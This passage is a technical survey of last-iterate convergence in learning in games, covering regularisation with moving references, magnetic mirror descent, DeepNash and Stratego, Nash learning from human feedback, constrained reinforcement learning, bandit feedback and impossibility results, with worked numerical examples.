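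Averaging weights can still help when the networks are similar. At w = 1.0 and w = 1.2, the average strategy and the average weight both give 75%. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a network for a real-time strategy game and found that a moving average of its weights consistently played better than the last network. The averaged network won 189 of 256 games against one of the two strongest human players and 32 of 50 against the other. But a moving average depends mostly on recent networks, so it smooths the last strategy and does not reproduce the time average in the regret theorems.

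### Penalise, settle, move the reference

Optimistic and extragradient updates make the last strategy converge by changing how players respond to the game. Regularisation changes the game itself:

1. Choose a reference strategy for each player, such as equal probabilities for all actions.
2. Charge each player a penalty for distance from its reference, and let both learn until play settles.
3. Make the strategies on which play has settled the new references, and go back to step 2.

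On f(x, y) = xy, with reference (a, b) and a penalty of strength μ, the payoff becomes

xy + (μ/2)(x − a)² − (μ/2)(y − b)².

Both slopes are zero, so that neither player can improve, at a single point:

x = (μ²a − μb)/(1 + μ²), y = (μa + μ²b)/(1 + μ²).

Each GDA step now multiplies the squared distance from this point by (1 − ημ)² + η². With η = 0.1 and μ = 1, the factor is 0.82, so play spirals quickly towards the point. The factor stays below 1 as long as η is below 2μ/(1 + μ²), so a weak penalty requires small steps.

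The point is not the equilibrium of the original game. Its squared distance from (0, 0) is μ²/(1 + μ²) times that of the reference, or half with μ = 1. A fixed reference leaves this bias forever, while a moving one halves the squared distance with every reset. From a start at (1, 0), which is also the first reference, the distances from equilibrium are:

| GDA steps (η = 0.1, μ = 1) | Fixed reference | Reference reset every 50 steps |
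|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.0009 |

Once play has fully settled, moving the reference is the same as taking the implicit step with step size 1/μ. By learning in the penalised game, the players approximately solve the equations that made that step impractical.

A weaker penalty causes less bias but slows convergence. With μ = 0.1 and a fixed reference, the penalised solution is only 0.1 from the equilibrium, but GDA needs about 930 steps to cover 99% of the distance to that solution, compared with 47 steps for μ = 1.

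The same reasoning works in every zero-sum matrix game. Here z = (x, y) is a pair of strategies, xᵀAy is Row's loss, and F(z) = (Ay, −Aᵀx) gives the slopes of the two players' losses.

1. For any two pairs z and z′, the product (F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) is exactly zero, because Row's part and Column's part cancel. Nothing in the original game pulls play inwards.
2. A squared-distance penalty of strength μ adds μ|z − z′|² to this product.
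3. Suppose z and z′ both solve the penalised game. Then no player can lower its loss by moving from z towards z′ or back. Adding up these conditions gives μ|z − z′|² ≤ 0, so z and z′ are the same pair.
4. Now let z′ be the solution and z the current play. A gradient step reduces the squared distance by at least 2ημ|z − z′|², and its finite size adds back only a term of order η². If η is small enough for the given μ, play approaches the solution geometrically.

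### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, apply this idea to probabilities. In each round of their method, magnetic mirror descent, a player chooses the strategy π that maximises

expected payoff − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π(t)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, π(t) is the current strategy and ρ is the reference, or "magnet". If action i currently earns q(i), its new probability is proportional to

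[π(i) · ρ(i)^(αη) · exp(η q(i))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

With α = 0, this is MWU. With α above zero, the outer exponent is below 1, so old payoffs lose a little influence every round, which doesn't happen in OMWU. For α = η = 0.1, a payoff's influence halves about every 70 rounds.

Sokota and colleagues prove that play converges geometrically to the unique solution of the penalised game if η is at most α/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff. The divergence from the solution shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per round, or about 1% with the numbers above. Their proof also covers sequential games such as poker, if the players represent their strategies suitably.

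If the magnet gives all actions equal probability, the solution is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses action i with probability proportional to exp(q(i)/α). Better actions are more likely, but every action keeps a positive probability. The penalty is at most α ln n for a player with n actions, so the duality gap at the solution is at most α(ln n + ln m). The bias can still be noticeable. In the two-by-two game in which OMWU overshoots, Row should play bottom about 1% of the time. With α = 0.1 and this magnet, Row ends up playing it about 10% of the time, and the gap stays near 0.05.

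Sokota and colleagues tried to remove the bias either by gradually lowering α and the step size or by letting the magnet trail behind the current strategy. In four small games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, the last strategies of both versions approached Nash equilibrium. Both did about as well as CFR or better, although the variant CFR+ was still the strongest. Sokota and colleagues did not prove that either version converges. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) still say that magnetic mirror descent has guarantees only for quantal response equilibria, whereas methods that keep resetting the reference provably reach Nash equilibrium.

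### How often to move the reference

In *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023) worked out how fast a moving reference converges. They keep the penalty strength constant and reset the reference to the current strategy at fixed intervals. For squared-distance penalties, the proof goes as follows.

1. Within an interval, play approaches the solution of the current penalised game geometrically. An interval of order ln T rounds makes the remaining error negligible.
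2. If that solution lies close to the reference, the penalty has almost no slope there. The solution is then nearly an equilibrium of the original game as well.
3. After K resets, the distance between the reference and the solution is at most of order 1/√K.
4. T rounds contain about T/ln T intervals, which gives a gap of order (ln T)/√T for the last strategy.

This is almost the uniform rate of OGDA. The guarantee also covers some games with more than two players, including networks of zero-sum games. In three-player games of this kind, averaged over 100 runs, the method's last strategies came closer to equilibrium than those of MWU and OMWU. The guarantee still holds when the payoffs have random noise, but at the very slow rate of (ln T)/T^(1/10). *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2024) improves the rates to about 1/T without noise and T^(−1/7) with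 it.

These theorems favour intervals long enough for play to settle. In neural network training, however, a reference that is far out of date can pull the policy back to an exploitable strategy. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, a preprint by an independent researcher, compares periodic resets with a running average of past policies as the reference, and finds that the risk depends on the reference's maximum age. With resets every 200 steps, the reference was 100 steps old on average but up to 200 steps old just before a reset, and training collapsed in 10 of 40 runs. With a running average that stayed about 100 steps old, training collapsed in none of 40 runs. The advantage is modest, since the two methods tied at their best settings and their collapse rates over the full range of settings did not differ significantly.

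### DeepNash and Stratego

The best-known use of a moving reference is DeepNash, which Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2022. It plays Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. There are over 10³³ possible arrangements, and a game often takes hundreds of moves. Poker programs break poker into smaller parts and search those, but Stratego is hard to divide this way.

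DeepNash learned by playing against itself and used no search. Its core method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, puts the penalty into the rewards. When a player chooses action a, which its policy plays with probability π(a) and the reference policy plays with probability σ(a), its reward falls by μ ln(π(a)/σ(a)) and the opponent's rises by the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. The network trains on these modified rewards, its current policy then becomes the new reference, and the cycle repeats. Perolat and colleagues had developed the idea in 2021 to prevent the recurrence seen in continuous-time FTRL.

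DeepNash beat the existing Stratego programs and ranked in the top three among human experts on the Gravon games platform, in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. DeepMind (2022) explained the aim in terms of exploitability, saying that a player with a perfect equilibrium strategy would win at least half the time against any opponent. DeepNash only approximates such a strategy. Its high rank shows that it did well against the people it played, but doesn't rule out a weakness that someone could exploit.

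It is no longer the strongest program. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that human players remained superior until their own program, Ataraxos. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its training cost a few thousand dollars. Niemeijer could study the program over three weeks while its strategy stayed fixed. This is a harder test of a final strategy than single games against strangers, although 20 games against one person still leave much of the strategy untested.

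Ataraxos starts training with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both together. The reason is the same as for xy, where the step size must stay below about 2μ for small μ. As the penalty weakens to remove the bias, the steps must shrink with it or play starts to cycle again. Ataraxos also searches before each move, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of regularisation. Straka and colleagues added only an entropy bonus, which amounts to a penalty for distance from equal probabilities, and used neither search nor a moving reference.

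### Language models in a preference game

The same problem arises when developers train language models on human preferences. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model turns the comparisons into a score for each answer, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. Scores always rank the answers, even when people's preferences don't form a ranking.

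Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are all the same, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair instead of 70%.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the scores with a preference model, trained to estimate how likely people are to prefer one answer to another for a given prompt. Developers then treat training as a game between two language models, in which a model wins by producing the preferred answer. In the example, this game is a version of rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium policy uses each answer a third of the time and wins at least 50% of the time against any other policy.

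A model that trains against itself can cycle here. When it mostly answers B, training pushes it towards A, then towards C, then back to B. Its average strategy over training may be close to the ideal mixture, but users get the strategy it had when training stopped. If the final model always answers B, a rival that answers A wins 70% of comparisons.

Developers usually also penalise divergence from the original model, which keeps the tuned model close to text it already writes well. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), this penalty makes the equilibrium unique. It also biases the equilibrium towards the original model, which is partly intended here. At the penalised equilibrium, a rival can win more than half of its comparisons with the tuned model only if it diverges more from the original.

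Several methods claim convergence of the last policy:

- *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) lists *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2025) as having this property, based on mirror descent in a game with a divergence penalty.
- *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) brings the extragradient step to preference games.
- *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence with high probability for simple self-play, but its analysis also points to possible instability. It therefore embeds self-play in the proximal point method, the implicit step that a moving reference approximates, and proves convergence for the combination too.

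The last of these is closest to real training because it analyses policies that depend on parameters. Many earlier proofs assume the learner can set each answer's probability directly, which is not possible with a neural network.

Experiments provide less evidence for convergence than the theorems do. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that on a text summarisation task, a Nash-trained model, MD1, won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF. This is a clear improvement over one opponent, but it does not show whether MD1's policy had stopped changing or how close it is to equilibrium. Measuring that distance would require training a new model specifically to beat MD1.

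### When safety violations cancel out

Games also arise in training a single agent that must respect a safety limit. A standard approach adds a second "player" that raises a penalty weight λ while the policy breaks the limit and lowers λ while the policy stays below it.

Consider a delivery robot that can drive fast, with reward 1 and risk 1, or slowly, with reward 0 and risk 0. Its expected risk must not exceed 0.5. If it drives fast with probability p, the two players compete over

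p − λ(p − 0.5),

which the policy wants large and the weight wants small. The best policy within the limit is p = 0.5, and the matching weight is λ = 1. With x = p − 0.5 and y = λ − 1, the expression becomes 0.5 − xy. The policy therefore wants xy small and the weight wants it large, so this is the game in which GDA spirals outwards.

The usual guarantee doesn't reveal this because it bounds only the average violation, not the violation in any single round. The weight changes by η(p − 0.5) in each round and cannot fall below zero, so the violations over T rounds, with over-compliance counted as negative, sum to at most (λ(T) − λ(0))/η. With η = 0.1, if λ starts at 0 and is 2 after 10,000 rounds, the average violation is at most 0.002. But if the robot drives fast 90% of the time in half of the rounds and 10% in the other half, the average risk is exactly 0.5, even though the policy exceeds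 the limit by 0.4 in the first half. A developer who stops training in one of those rounds deploys a policy that violates the limit.

A stricter measure adds up only the violations, so over-compliance in one round cannot offset a violation in another. In the example, it averages 0.2 per round instead of zero. This measure also improves if the last policy converges. When the violation in round t is at most c/√t, the violations over T rounds sum to at most 2c√T, so their average tends to zero. In the robot's game, optimistic updates, extragradient updates and regularisation can all make the last policy converge.

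The bias of a fixed reference makes the robot permanently break its safety limit here. Suppose the developer penalises distance from p = 0.5 and λ = 0 with strength μ = 0.1. The weight λ stops rising when the violation equals μλ, so play settles at p = 0.599, where the robot exceeds the limit by about 0.1. The developer can offset this bias by tightening the limit in advance, or remove it by moving the reference each time play settles. With a moving reference, the violation is below 0.001 after play has settled for the third time.

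Another response is to fix the weight and charge only for violations, so that the policy maximises

p − Λ · max(0, p − 0.5).

With Λ = 2, this rises until p = 0.5 and falls beyond it. There is no second player, so nothing cycles, and over-compliance in one round cannot offset a violation in another. Gradient steps can still overshoot the limit, by at most 0.1 with η = 0.1, and smaller steps reduce the overshoot. However, the developer must know how large a weight is enough. With Λ = 0.8, the gain from driving fast exceeds the penalty even beyond the limit, so the robot ends up at p = 1.

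## Can play settle with less information, or in other kinds of game?

The convergence results so far mostly assume that the game is zero-sum and that each player sees what every action would have earned against the opponent's exact mixed strategy. Real players usually see much less. In matching pennies, Row sees only whether Column's coin shows heads or tails, not that Column plays heads with probability 0.5.

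### Learners who see only actions

Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, prove that for a large class of learners, this difference alone keeps play from settling. Their theorem covers games with two players and two actions each in which every Nash equilibrium is fully mixed. It places three conditions on each learner:

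- Its regret grows no faster than √T whatever the opponent does, which is the best possible rate.
- It is mean-based, which means that it uses only the round number and the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose each action.
- It is monotonic. In any given round, a higher share of heads can move its strategy in only one direction.

MWU and other FTRL rules satisfy all three if their step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. If both players use such rules, even different ones, their mixed strategies cannot converge to equilibrium with probability one.

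1. Suppose Column plays its equilibrium strategy for most of t rounds and then shows heads in each of the last c√t rounds. If Row barely reacted, its regret would exceed the √t limit once c is large enough. So Row must move a fixed distance away from equilibrium during such a run.
2. A mean-based Row sees the run only as an excess of heads of order √t in the total count.
3. Equilibrium play also produces an excess of this size by luck, with a probability that does not shrink as t grows.
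4. Row cannot tell luck from a real change, so it keeps moving away from equilibrium, however long it has been playing.

This happens even if Column plays its equilibrium strategy in every round. Over 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, Column's counts of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. With Freund and Schapire's step size and losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, an excess of 100 heads raises Row's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.76. A difference of at least 100 in either direction occurs about a third of the time. Over a million rounds the typical difference is 1,000, but the step size is a tenth as large, so Row's probability moves just as far from 0.5.

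Smaller steps would make Row's play fluctuate less. With η = 0.001, an excess of 100 heads moves its probability only to 0.52. But if Column always showed heads, Row's regret would be about 690, compared with about 60 under the larger step size. Row can ignore luck only if it also responds slowly to real changes, and the theorem doesn't cover rules that respond this slowly.

Optimism does not help here, because OMWU counts the opponent's latest action twice, which changes the total by at most one, while chance changes it by order √t. Muthukumar and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that give extra weight to any fixed number of recent actions, and to versions of MWU that adapt their step size to the data. OMWU's convergence theorem is consistent with this because it assumes that players see each other's mixed strategies, which Muthukumar and colleagues call "telepathic" play.

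They conjecture that the theorem holds without the monotonicity condition. The mean-based condition matters more. A learner that steadily discounts older rounds does not satisfy it, so the theorem does not apply to that learner.

### Bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback, Row doesn't see the loss from its other action, but it can estimate it. If Row plays action i with probability x(i) and loses ℓ, it records a loss of ℓ/x(i) for that action and zero for the other. Dividing by x(i) makes the estimate right on average, because Row plays action i in only a share x(i) of rounds. The estimate is also noisy, since an action with a probability of 1% gets an estimate of zero in about 99 rounds out of 100 and up to 100 in the other.

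Average strategies still converge at order 1/√t. The rates proved for the last iterate came later and are slower. In 2023, Cai and colleagues proved a rate of t^(−1/8) with high probability, and in 2025 *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* improved it to t^(−1/5). In 2026, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues reached t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*.

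The exponent can't improve further if players do not see each other's actions, as Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *The Harder Path*. Their proof uses a pair of games that are hard for Row to tell apart. Row's average losses are as follows, where ε is either 0.05 or −0.05 and Row does not know which:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

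In both games, Column's equilibrium strategy is to play left half the time. Row should play top 59% of the time if ε is 0.05 and 43% of the time if it is −0.05.

1. If Column plays left exactly half the time, both of Row's actions lose 1/2 on average, whatever ε is. Row then learns nothing about which game it is in.
2. If Column plays left with probability 1/2 + δ, the average loss from top differs between the two games by 4δ|ε|. Row needs on the order of 1/(δε)² rounds to detect so small a difference in noisy losses.
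3. Column's strategy must converge too, so δ can be no larger than the order of the gap that the rule guarantees.
4. Let both δ and ε be of size g. Detection then takes on the order of 1/g⁴ rounds, so after t rounds the guaranteed gap is at least of order t^(−1/4).

As Column approaches equilibrium in this game, Row loses the information it needs. If the gap only has to be small in expectation, Column can help by playing far from equilibrium in a small share g of rounds. Row then gets about gt informative rounds and needs 1/g² of them, so the best possible rate is t^(−1/3).

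The differences between these exponents are large in practice. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a gap ten times smaller takes the following increase in the number of rounds:

| What players observe | Guaranteed gap, with high probability | Increase in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (2023) | t^(−1/8) | 100,000,000 times |
| Own payoff (2025) | t^(−1/5) | 100,000 times |
| Own payoff (2026) | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
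| Own payoff and opponent's action (2026) | t^(−1/2) | 100 times |

The 2026 rule for players who see only their own payoffs combines noisy estimates with a penalty whose strength, τ, fades over time. The penalty makes play settle but introduces a bias of order τ. A simplified calculation shows where the rate comes from.

1. In each round the penalty shrinks the squared error by a share of about 2τη, and noise adds about η². The two balance when the squared error is of order η/τ.
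2. The penalty must act fast enough to matter within t rounds, so τη must be at least of order 1/t.
3. With τη = 1/t, the error is of order 1/(τ√t). It equals the bias when τ = t^(−1/4), which makes the step size t^(−3/4).

After 10,000 rounds, this step size is η = 0.001, the value that kept Row's play steady in matching pennies. The fading penalty also discounts old observations, so the rule is not mean-based.

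The penalty is a log-barrier, −Σ log x(i), which grows without bound as any probability approaches zero. It keeps every action played often enough to limit the noise in the estimates.

Two earlier methods, which Fiegel and colleagues proposed in 2025, made stronger assumptions. One required the players to share a random number so that they would explore in the same rounds, and the other required knowing in advance how long play would last. The 2026 rule needs neither, but its proof does not compute the constants. In *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, Zhang (2026) works out from that proof that the bound grows with the square of the number of actions. With ten actions, and ignoring all other factors, the bound after t rounds is 100 · t^(−1/4), which falls to 1 only after 100 million rounds. Fiegel and colleagues expect the constants to be reasonable in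 practice.

Players who choose from a continuous range, such as quantities or routes, can also reach t^(−1/4) with high probability, as Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*. The players see the exact payoff of the point they choose, which in a matrix game would be the expected payoff of a mixed strategy. Each player alternates between its current strategy and a slight variation and subtracts one payoff from the other, so it learns about the variation without moving far from its current strategy. If payoffs came from randomly drawn actions, the noise would hide such a small difference.

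### When the opponent's actions are visible

Firms often see their rivals' prices, and a developer running self-play can record both players' actions. If Row could see Column's actions in the pair of games above, it could compare its losses against left and right, and would learn about ε even if Column played each action half the time.

Turning this information into fast convergence is still difficult. In the simplest method, both players play their best current estimate but choose at random with probability γ. They then try any particular pair of unattractive actions in about a γ² fraction of rounds, which leaves an estimation error of order 1/(γ√t). The random choices also add a gap of order γ. The two are equal at γ = t^(−1/4), so this method does no better than the best rule for players who can't see each other's actions.

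A single learner facing fixed odds can do better by dropping actions once they look bad and exploring only the rest. Hait and colleagues show why this fails in games. Row's losses in their example are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

If both players choose action 3, the duality gap is 2ε. They can learn ε only if one of them plays action 2 while the other plays action 3. Those pairs of actions have a gap of 1 + ε, so players who had stopped playing them because they were bad could never find out how good their remaining choice was.

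In a method by Hait and colleagues, players instead keep every action in use and adjust its probability. They hold their strategies fixed for a period, estimate the payoff matrix from what they observed, solve that estimated game with a log-barrier penalty, and then play the solution for a period twice as long. Over a million rounds, players change strategy only about 20 times. With d actions per player, the gap is of order d²/√t, up to logarithmic factors. In experiments on security games, this method converged faster than rules that ignore the opponent's actions.

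Zhang improves the bound to order √(d/t), again up to logarithmic factors. No method can do better, because if Column's choice makes no difference, the game reduces to a single player looking for the best of d actions, which needs on the order of d/ε² observations. As in the accelerated method based on OMWU, each player privately runs a variant of MWU and plays a running average of its private strategies. Each phase of learning halves the bound on the gap. The strategy from the previous phase keeps a large weight in the average, so play stays close to equilibrium while the private learners explore.

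The theoretical constants are very large. With ten actions and 95% confidence, Zhang's formulas imply that the first phase lasts at least 48 million rounds and only lowers the bound on the gap from 2 to 1. The method also requires both players to observe the same actions and the same payoff. They must run matching copies of the computation because each needs the other's private strategy for its own estimates. A developer who controls both sides can easily arrange this, but rival firms would first have to agree on the algorithm.

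### Monotone games

Zero-sum matrix games lie on the edge of a larger class. Let z be the strategies of all players together, and let F(z) collect the slopes of their losses, each with respect to the player's own strategy. A game is monotone if

(F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ 0

for any two z and z′. In a zero-sum matrix game this product is always exactly zero. If it is at least μ|z − z′|² for some μ > 0, the game is strongly monotone, and simultaneous gradient steps converge geometrically if they are small enough. The penalties used in regularisation work by making a game strongly monotone.

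Some markets have this property without any penalty. Suppose two firms with no costs choose quantities a and b, and the price is 12 − a − b. The first firm's profit is a(12 − a − b), whose slope in a is 12 − 2a − b, and the only equilibrium has both firms producing 4. If both take gradient steps with η = 0.1, the sum of their deviations from 4 shrinks by 30% a round and the difference by 10%. If they start at 2 and 8, both are within 0.02 of equilibrium after 50 rounds.

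In games that are only monotone, GDA can spiral outwards as it does on xy, while extragradient and OGDA converge. Fiegel and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues (2024) with extending the t^(−1/8) rate under bandit feedback to smooth monotone games.

In *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022) show that players do not all have to use the same rule for play to settle in games where their regrets can never sum to less than zero. These include networks of zero-sum games and some two-player games that are not zero-sum.

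1. As in zero-sum matrix games, the bound on optimistic players' combined regret has a negative term for how much they move, which outweighs their forecast errors if the steps are small enough.
2. The combined regret cannot be negative, so the squared movements over all rounds add up to at most a constant.
3. In some round among the first T, all players therefore move by at most order 1/√T. For the optimistic rules in the paper, such a small movement means that play is close to equilibrium.

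The players can use different optimistic rules and different forecasts, provided each rule has a regret bound with such a negative term. The result bounds how long play takes to come near equilibrium but does not by itself show that play stays there.

### Potential games

In a potential game, a single function Φ of everyone's strategies tracks all the players' incentives. Whenever one player changes strategy alone, its payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. The game between two friends who want to meet at L or R has this property. They earn 2 and 1 if they meet at L, 1 and 2 if they meet at R, and nothing otherwise, which gives the following values of Φ:

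| | Second friend at L | Second friend at R |
|---|---|---|
| First friend at L | 2 | 1 |
| First friend at R | 0 | 2 |

For example, if both are at L and the first friend moves to R, that friend's payoff falls from 2 to 0, and so does Φ. Matching pennies has no potential, because Φ would have to rise with every profitable switch, and the players could take turns making such switches forever.

Gradient steps settle in potential games because each player climbs the same function.

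1. If steps are small enough, a round of simultaneous moves raises Φ by at least an amount proportional to the squared movement.
2. Φ has a maximum, so the squared movements over all rounds have a finite sum.
3. Some round among the first T therefore has a movement of at most order 1/√T, and a player who could still gain much from changing its strategy would have to move more than that.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that variants of mirror descent reach an ε-equilibrium in potential games within order 1/ε² rounds, even if players use different regularisers. If the game is only close to a potential game, play still gets close to equilibrium, with an error that depends on how far the game is from being one. The steps need to be small, because MWU with a fixed step size can become chaotic even in some potential games, such as congestion games with heavy demand.

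Play can also settle on a poor outcome. If one of two meeting places were worse for both friends, they would still settle on it when they started close enough to choosing it.

### Harmonic games

Matching pennies is a harmonic game, meaning that the players' incentives balance out instead of aligning. At any joint action, each player would gain or lose some amount by switching alone to each of its actions. A game is harmonic if these amounts, multiplied by some positive weights, sum to zero at every joint action. The weights can differ between players and actions but must be the same for every joint action.

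When both coins show heads in matching pennies, Row would lose 2 by switching and Column would gain 2, so the two changes sum to zero with equal weights. The same holds for the other three outcomes. If Column's winnings and losses were three times as large, the game would not be zero-sum, but weighting Row's changes by 3 and Column's by 1 would make them sum to zero again.

Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic. Some games with many players whose payoffs don't add up to a constant are also harmonic, and these need not be monotone. Harmonic games matter for the general theory because any finite game is the sum of a potential game, a harmonic game, and payoff terms that do not affect anyone's incentives.

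*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that optimistic and extragradient versions of FTRL converge geometrically in harmonic games. The proof starts from the same conserved quantity that keeps continuous-time FTRL in orbit in zero-sum games.

1. Every harmonic game has an interior equilibrium such that, with suitable weights, the players' combined gain from moving towards it is zero wherever play is.
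2. In continuous time, FTRL therefore keeps a weighted divergence from this equilibrium constant.
3. As in zero-sum games, an ordinary FTRL step raises the divergence and the implicit step lowers it.
4. Optimistic and extragradient steps stay close enough to the implicit step that the divergence still falls. Near equilibrium it falls in proportion to its current size, which gives the geometric rate.

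If the game has many equilibria, the theorem also shows that play ends up at the one with the smallest weighted divergence from the starting point, among those that satisfy the balance condition in step 1. Ordinary FTRL instead moves away from equilibrium in harmonic games made up of two-player interactions. Its divergence from an interior equilibrium grows geometrically until play leaves any fixed region around that equilibrium.

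The theorem requires penalties whose slope becomes infinite at the boundary, such as entropy or the log-barrier, which excludes the squared Euclidean norm. It also requires the game to be nondegenerate near the equilibria that play can reach, a condition that always holds for games made up of two-player interactions. It assumes that players see their exact expected payoffs, so sampling noise could still disturb their play.

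The guaranteed convergence may be very slow. The step size η can be at most 1/880, and less if the game's constants exceed 1. The exponent in the bound after t rounds is γη²t, where γ depends on the game and the starting point. With γ = 1 and the largest allowed step size, the bound halves about every 540,000 rounds.

### Can one rule settle in every game?

Anagnostides and colleagues point out that such a rule would let players compute a Nash equilibrium of any game just by playing it. If no-regret players' strategies converge, the distribution of their joint play converges to a product of independent strategies. This product must also be a coarse correlated equilibrium, and a coarse correlated equilibrium in which players randomise independently is a Nash equilibrium. Complexity theorists have strong evidence that no method can compute a Nash equilibrium of every game in a number of steps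 that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed that not knowing each other's payoffs can also keep players from reaching equilibrium. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, they call a rule uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs but not on the other players'. They consider smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that depend only on the players' current strategies, and prove that no uncoupled rule of this kind leads to equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. Matching pennies illustrates the idea, with p and q as the players' probabilities of heads.

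1. A rule that leads to equilibrium must stay put once it gets there.
2. Change Column's payoffs so that Column is indifferent when p = 0.6 instead of 0.5. The only equilibrium is now at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, so Row must stay put there.
3. Row does not know Column's payoffs. It must therefore also stay put at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 in the original game, and by the same argument at any other p when q = 0.5.
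4. Close to equilibrium, Row's movement thus depends only on Column's distance from 0.5, and Column's only on Row's. To a first approximation, dp/dt = b(q − 0.5) and dq/dt = c(p − 0.5).
5. If b and c have the same sign, play escapes in some direction. If they have opposite signs, it circles. Neither gives an inward pull.

The theorem requires the approach to equilibrium to be visible in this first approximation. It does not rule out rules with memory, such as OGDA, which can converge in matching pennies even though each player uses only its own payoffs. Players can also get around the theorem by searching at random, and Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that players who combine random search with some memory can reach approximate equilibria. This can take a very long time, because the players in effect try out strategies until nobody wants to change.

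Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and colleagues (2020) prove in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* that, under continuous-time FTRL, an equilibrium can attract all nearby play only if it is strict, meaning that each player has exactly one best reply and so does not randomise. Their proof builds on the volume argument used for zero-sum games, which works for any number of players and any payoffs. If a fully mixed equilibrium attracted all nearby play, a small region of payoff leads would have to shrink to a point, but its volume cannot change. The proof needs extra steps for equilibria in which players use only some of their actions, because some leads then grow without limit.

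The friends' game therefore has two outcomes where FTRL can settle, both friends at L or both at R. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the first friend goes to L with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, but FTRL play that starts nearby will generally not settle there. The theorem does not rule out individual paths that reach a mixed equilibrium. It does not cover optimistic updates, which do not preserve volume, so their convergence in harmonic games does not contradict it.

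In *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) allow rules to use everyone's payoffs. A rule only has to determine, in a continuous way, how play moves from the current strategies. They still find games in which no such rule leads to exactly the Nash equilibria from every starting point. Their broad definition of an end state includes any point to which play can return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges, and they require these points to be exactly the Nash equilibria.

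The key example is a degenerate game with three actions per player, whose equilibria form a closed loop. As a simplified picture, suppose the equilibria form a ring on a disc. If every path inside the ring led outwards to it, some point in the middle would have to stay still, and that point would be an end state without being an equilibrium. If the paths instead crossed from the left side of the ring to the right, no point inside would stay still, but small nudges along the ring could take play back to the left, so every point inside would count as an end state. The game's actual strategy space has four dimensions, and the proof uses Conley index theory, a branch of topology, to rule out every alternative.

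Almost any small change in this game's payoffs destroys the loop, but Milionis and colleagues also prove a version of the result for approximate equilibria that covers a set of games with positive volume. Both results allow convergence in special classes of games, and neither applies to rules that use randomness or remember more than the current strategies. A rule could also send most starting points to equilibrium while leaving some in a cycle.

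### Games that change over time

Optimistic forecasts can mislead players when the payoffs change between rounds, as when the game alternates between xy and −xy. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (Feng et al., 2023) shows that extragradient converges in unconstrained periodic games, while OGDA can diverge.

How much this matters depends on how often the game changes. Suppose the payoff switches between xy and −xy every k rounds, with k at least 2. In the round after a switch, OGDA's forecast has the wrong sign, so it takes a step three times the usual length. For small η, the effects on the squared distance from equilibrium are:

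| Round | Change in squared distance under OGDA |
|---|---|
| First after a switch | +7η² |
| Second after a switch | −5η² |
| Each later round | −η² |

The total over k rounds is (4 − k)η². With η = 0.1, OGDA's squared distance from equilibrium grows by about 1% every three rounds if the payoff switches that often, but shrinks by about 1% every five rounds if it switches every five. Extragradient shrinks the squared distance by about 1% every round, however often the payoff switches. The two methods behave more alike if the changes die out, and Feng and colleagues prove that both converge if the payoffs settle faster than 1/t.

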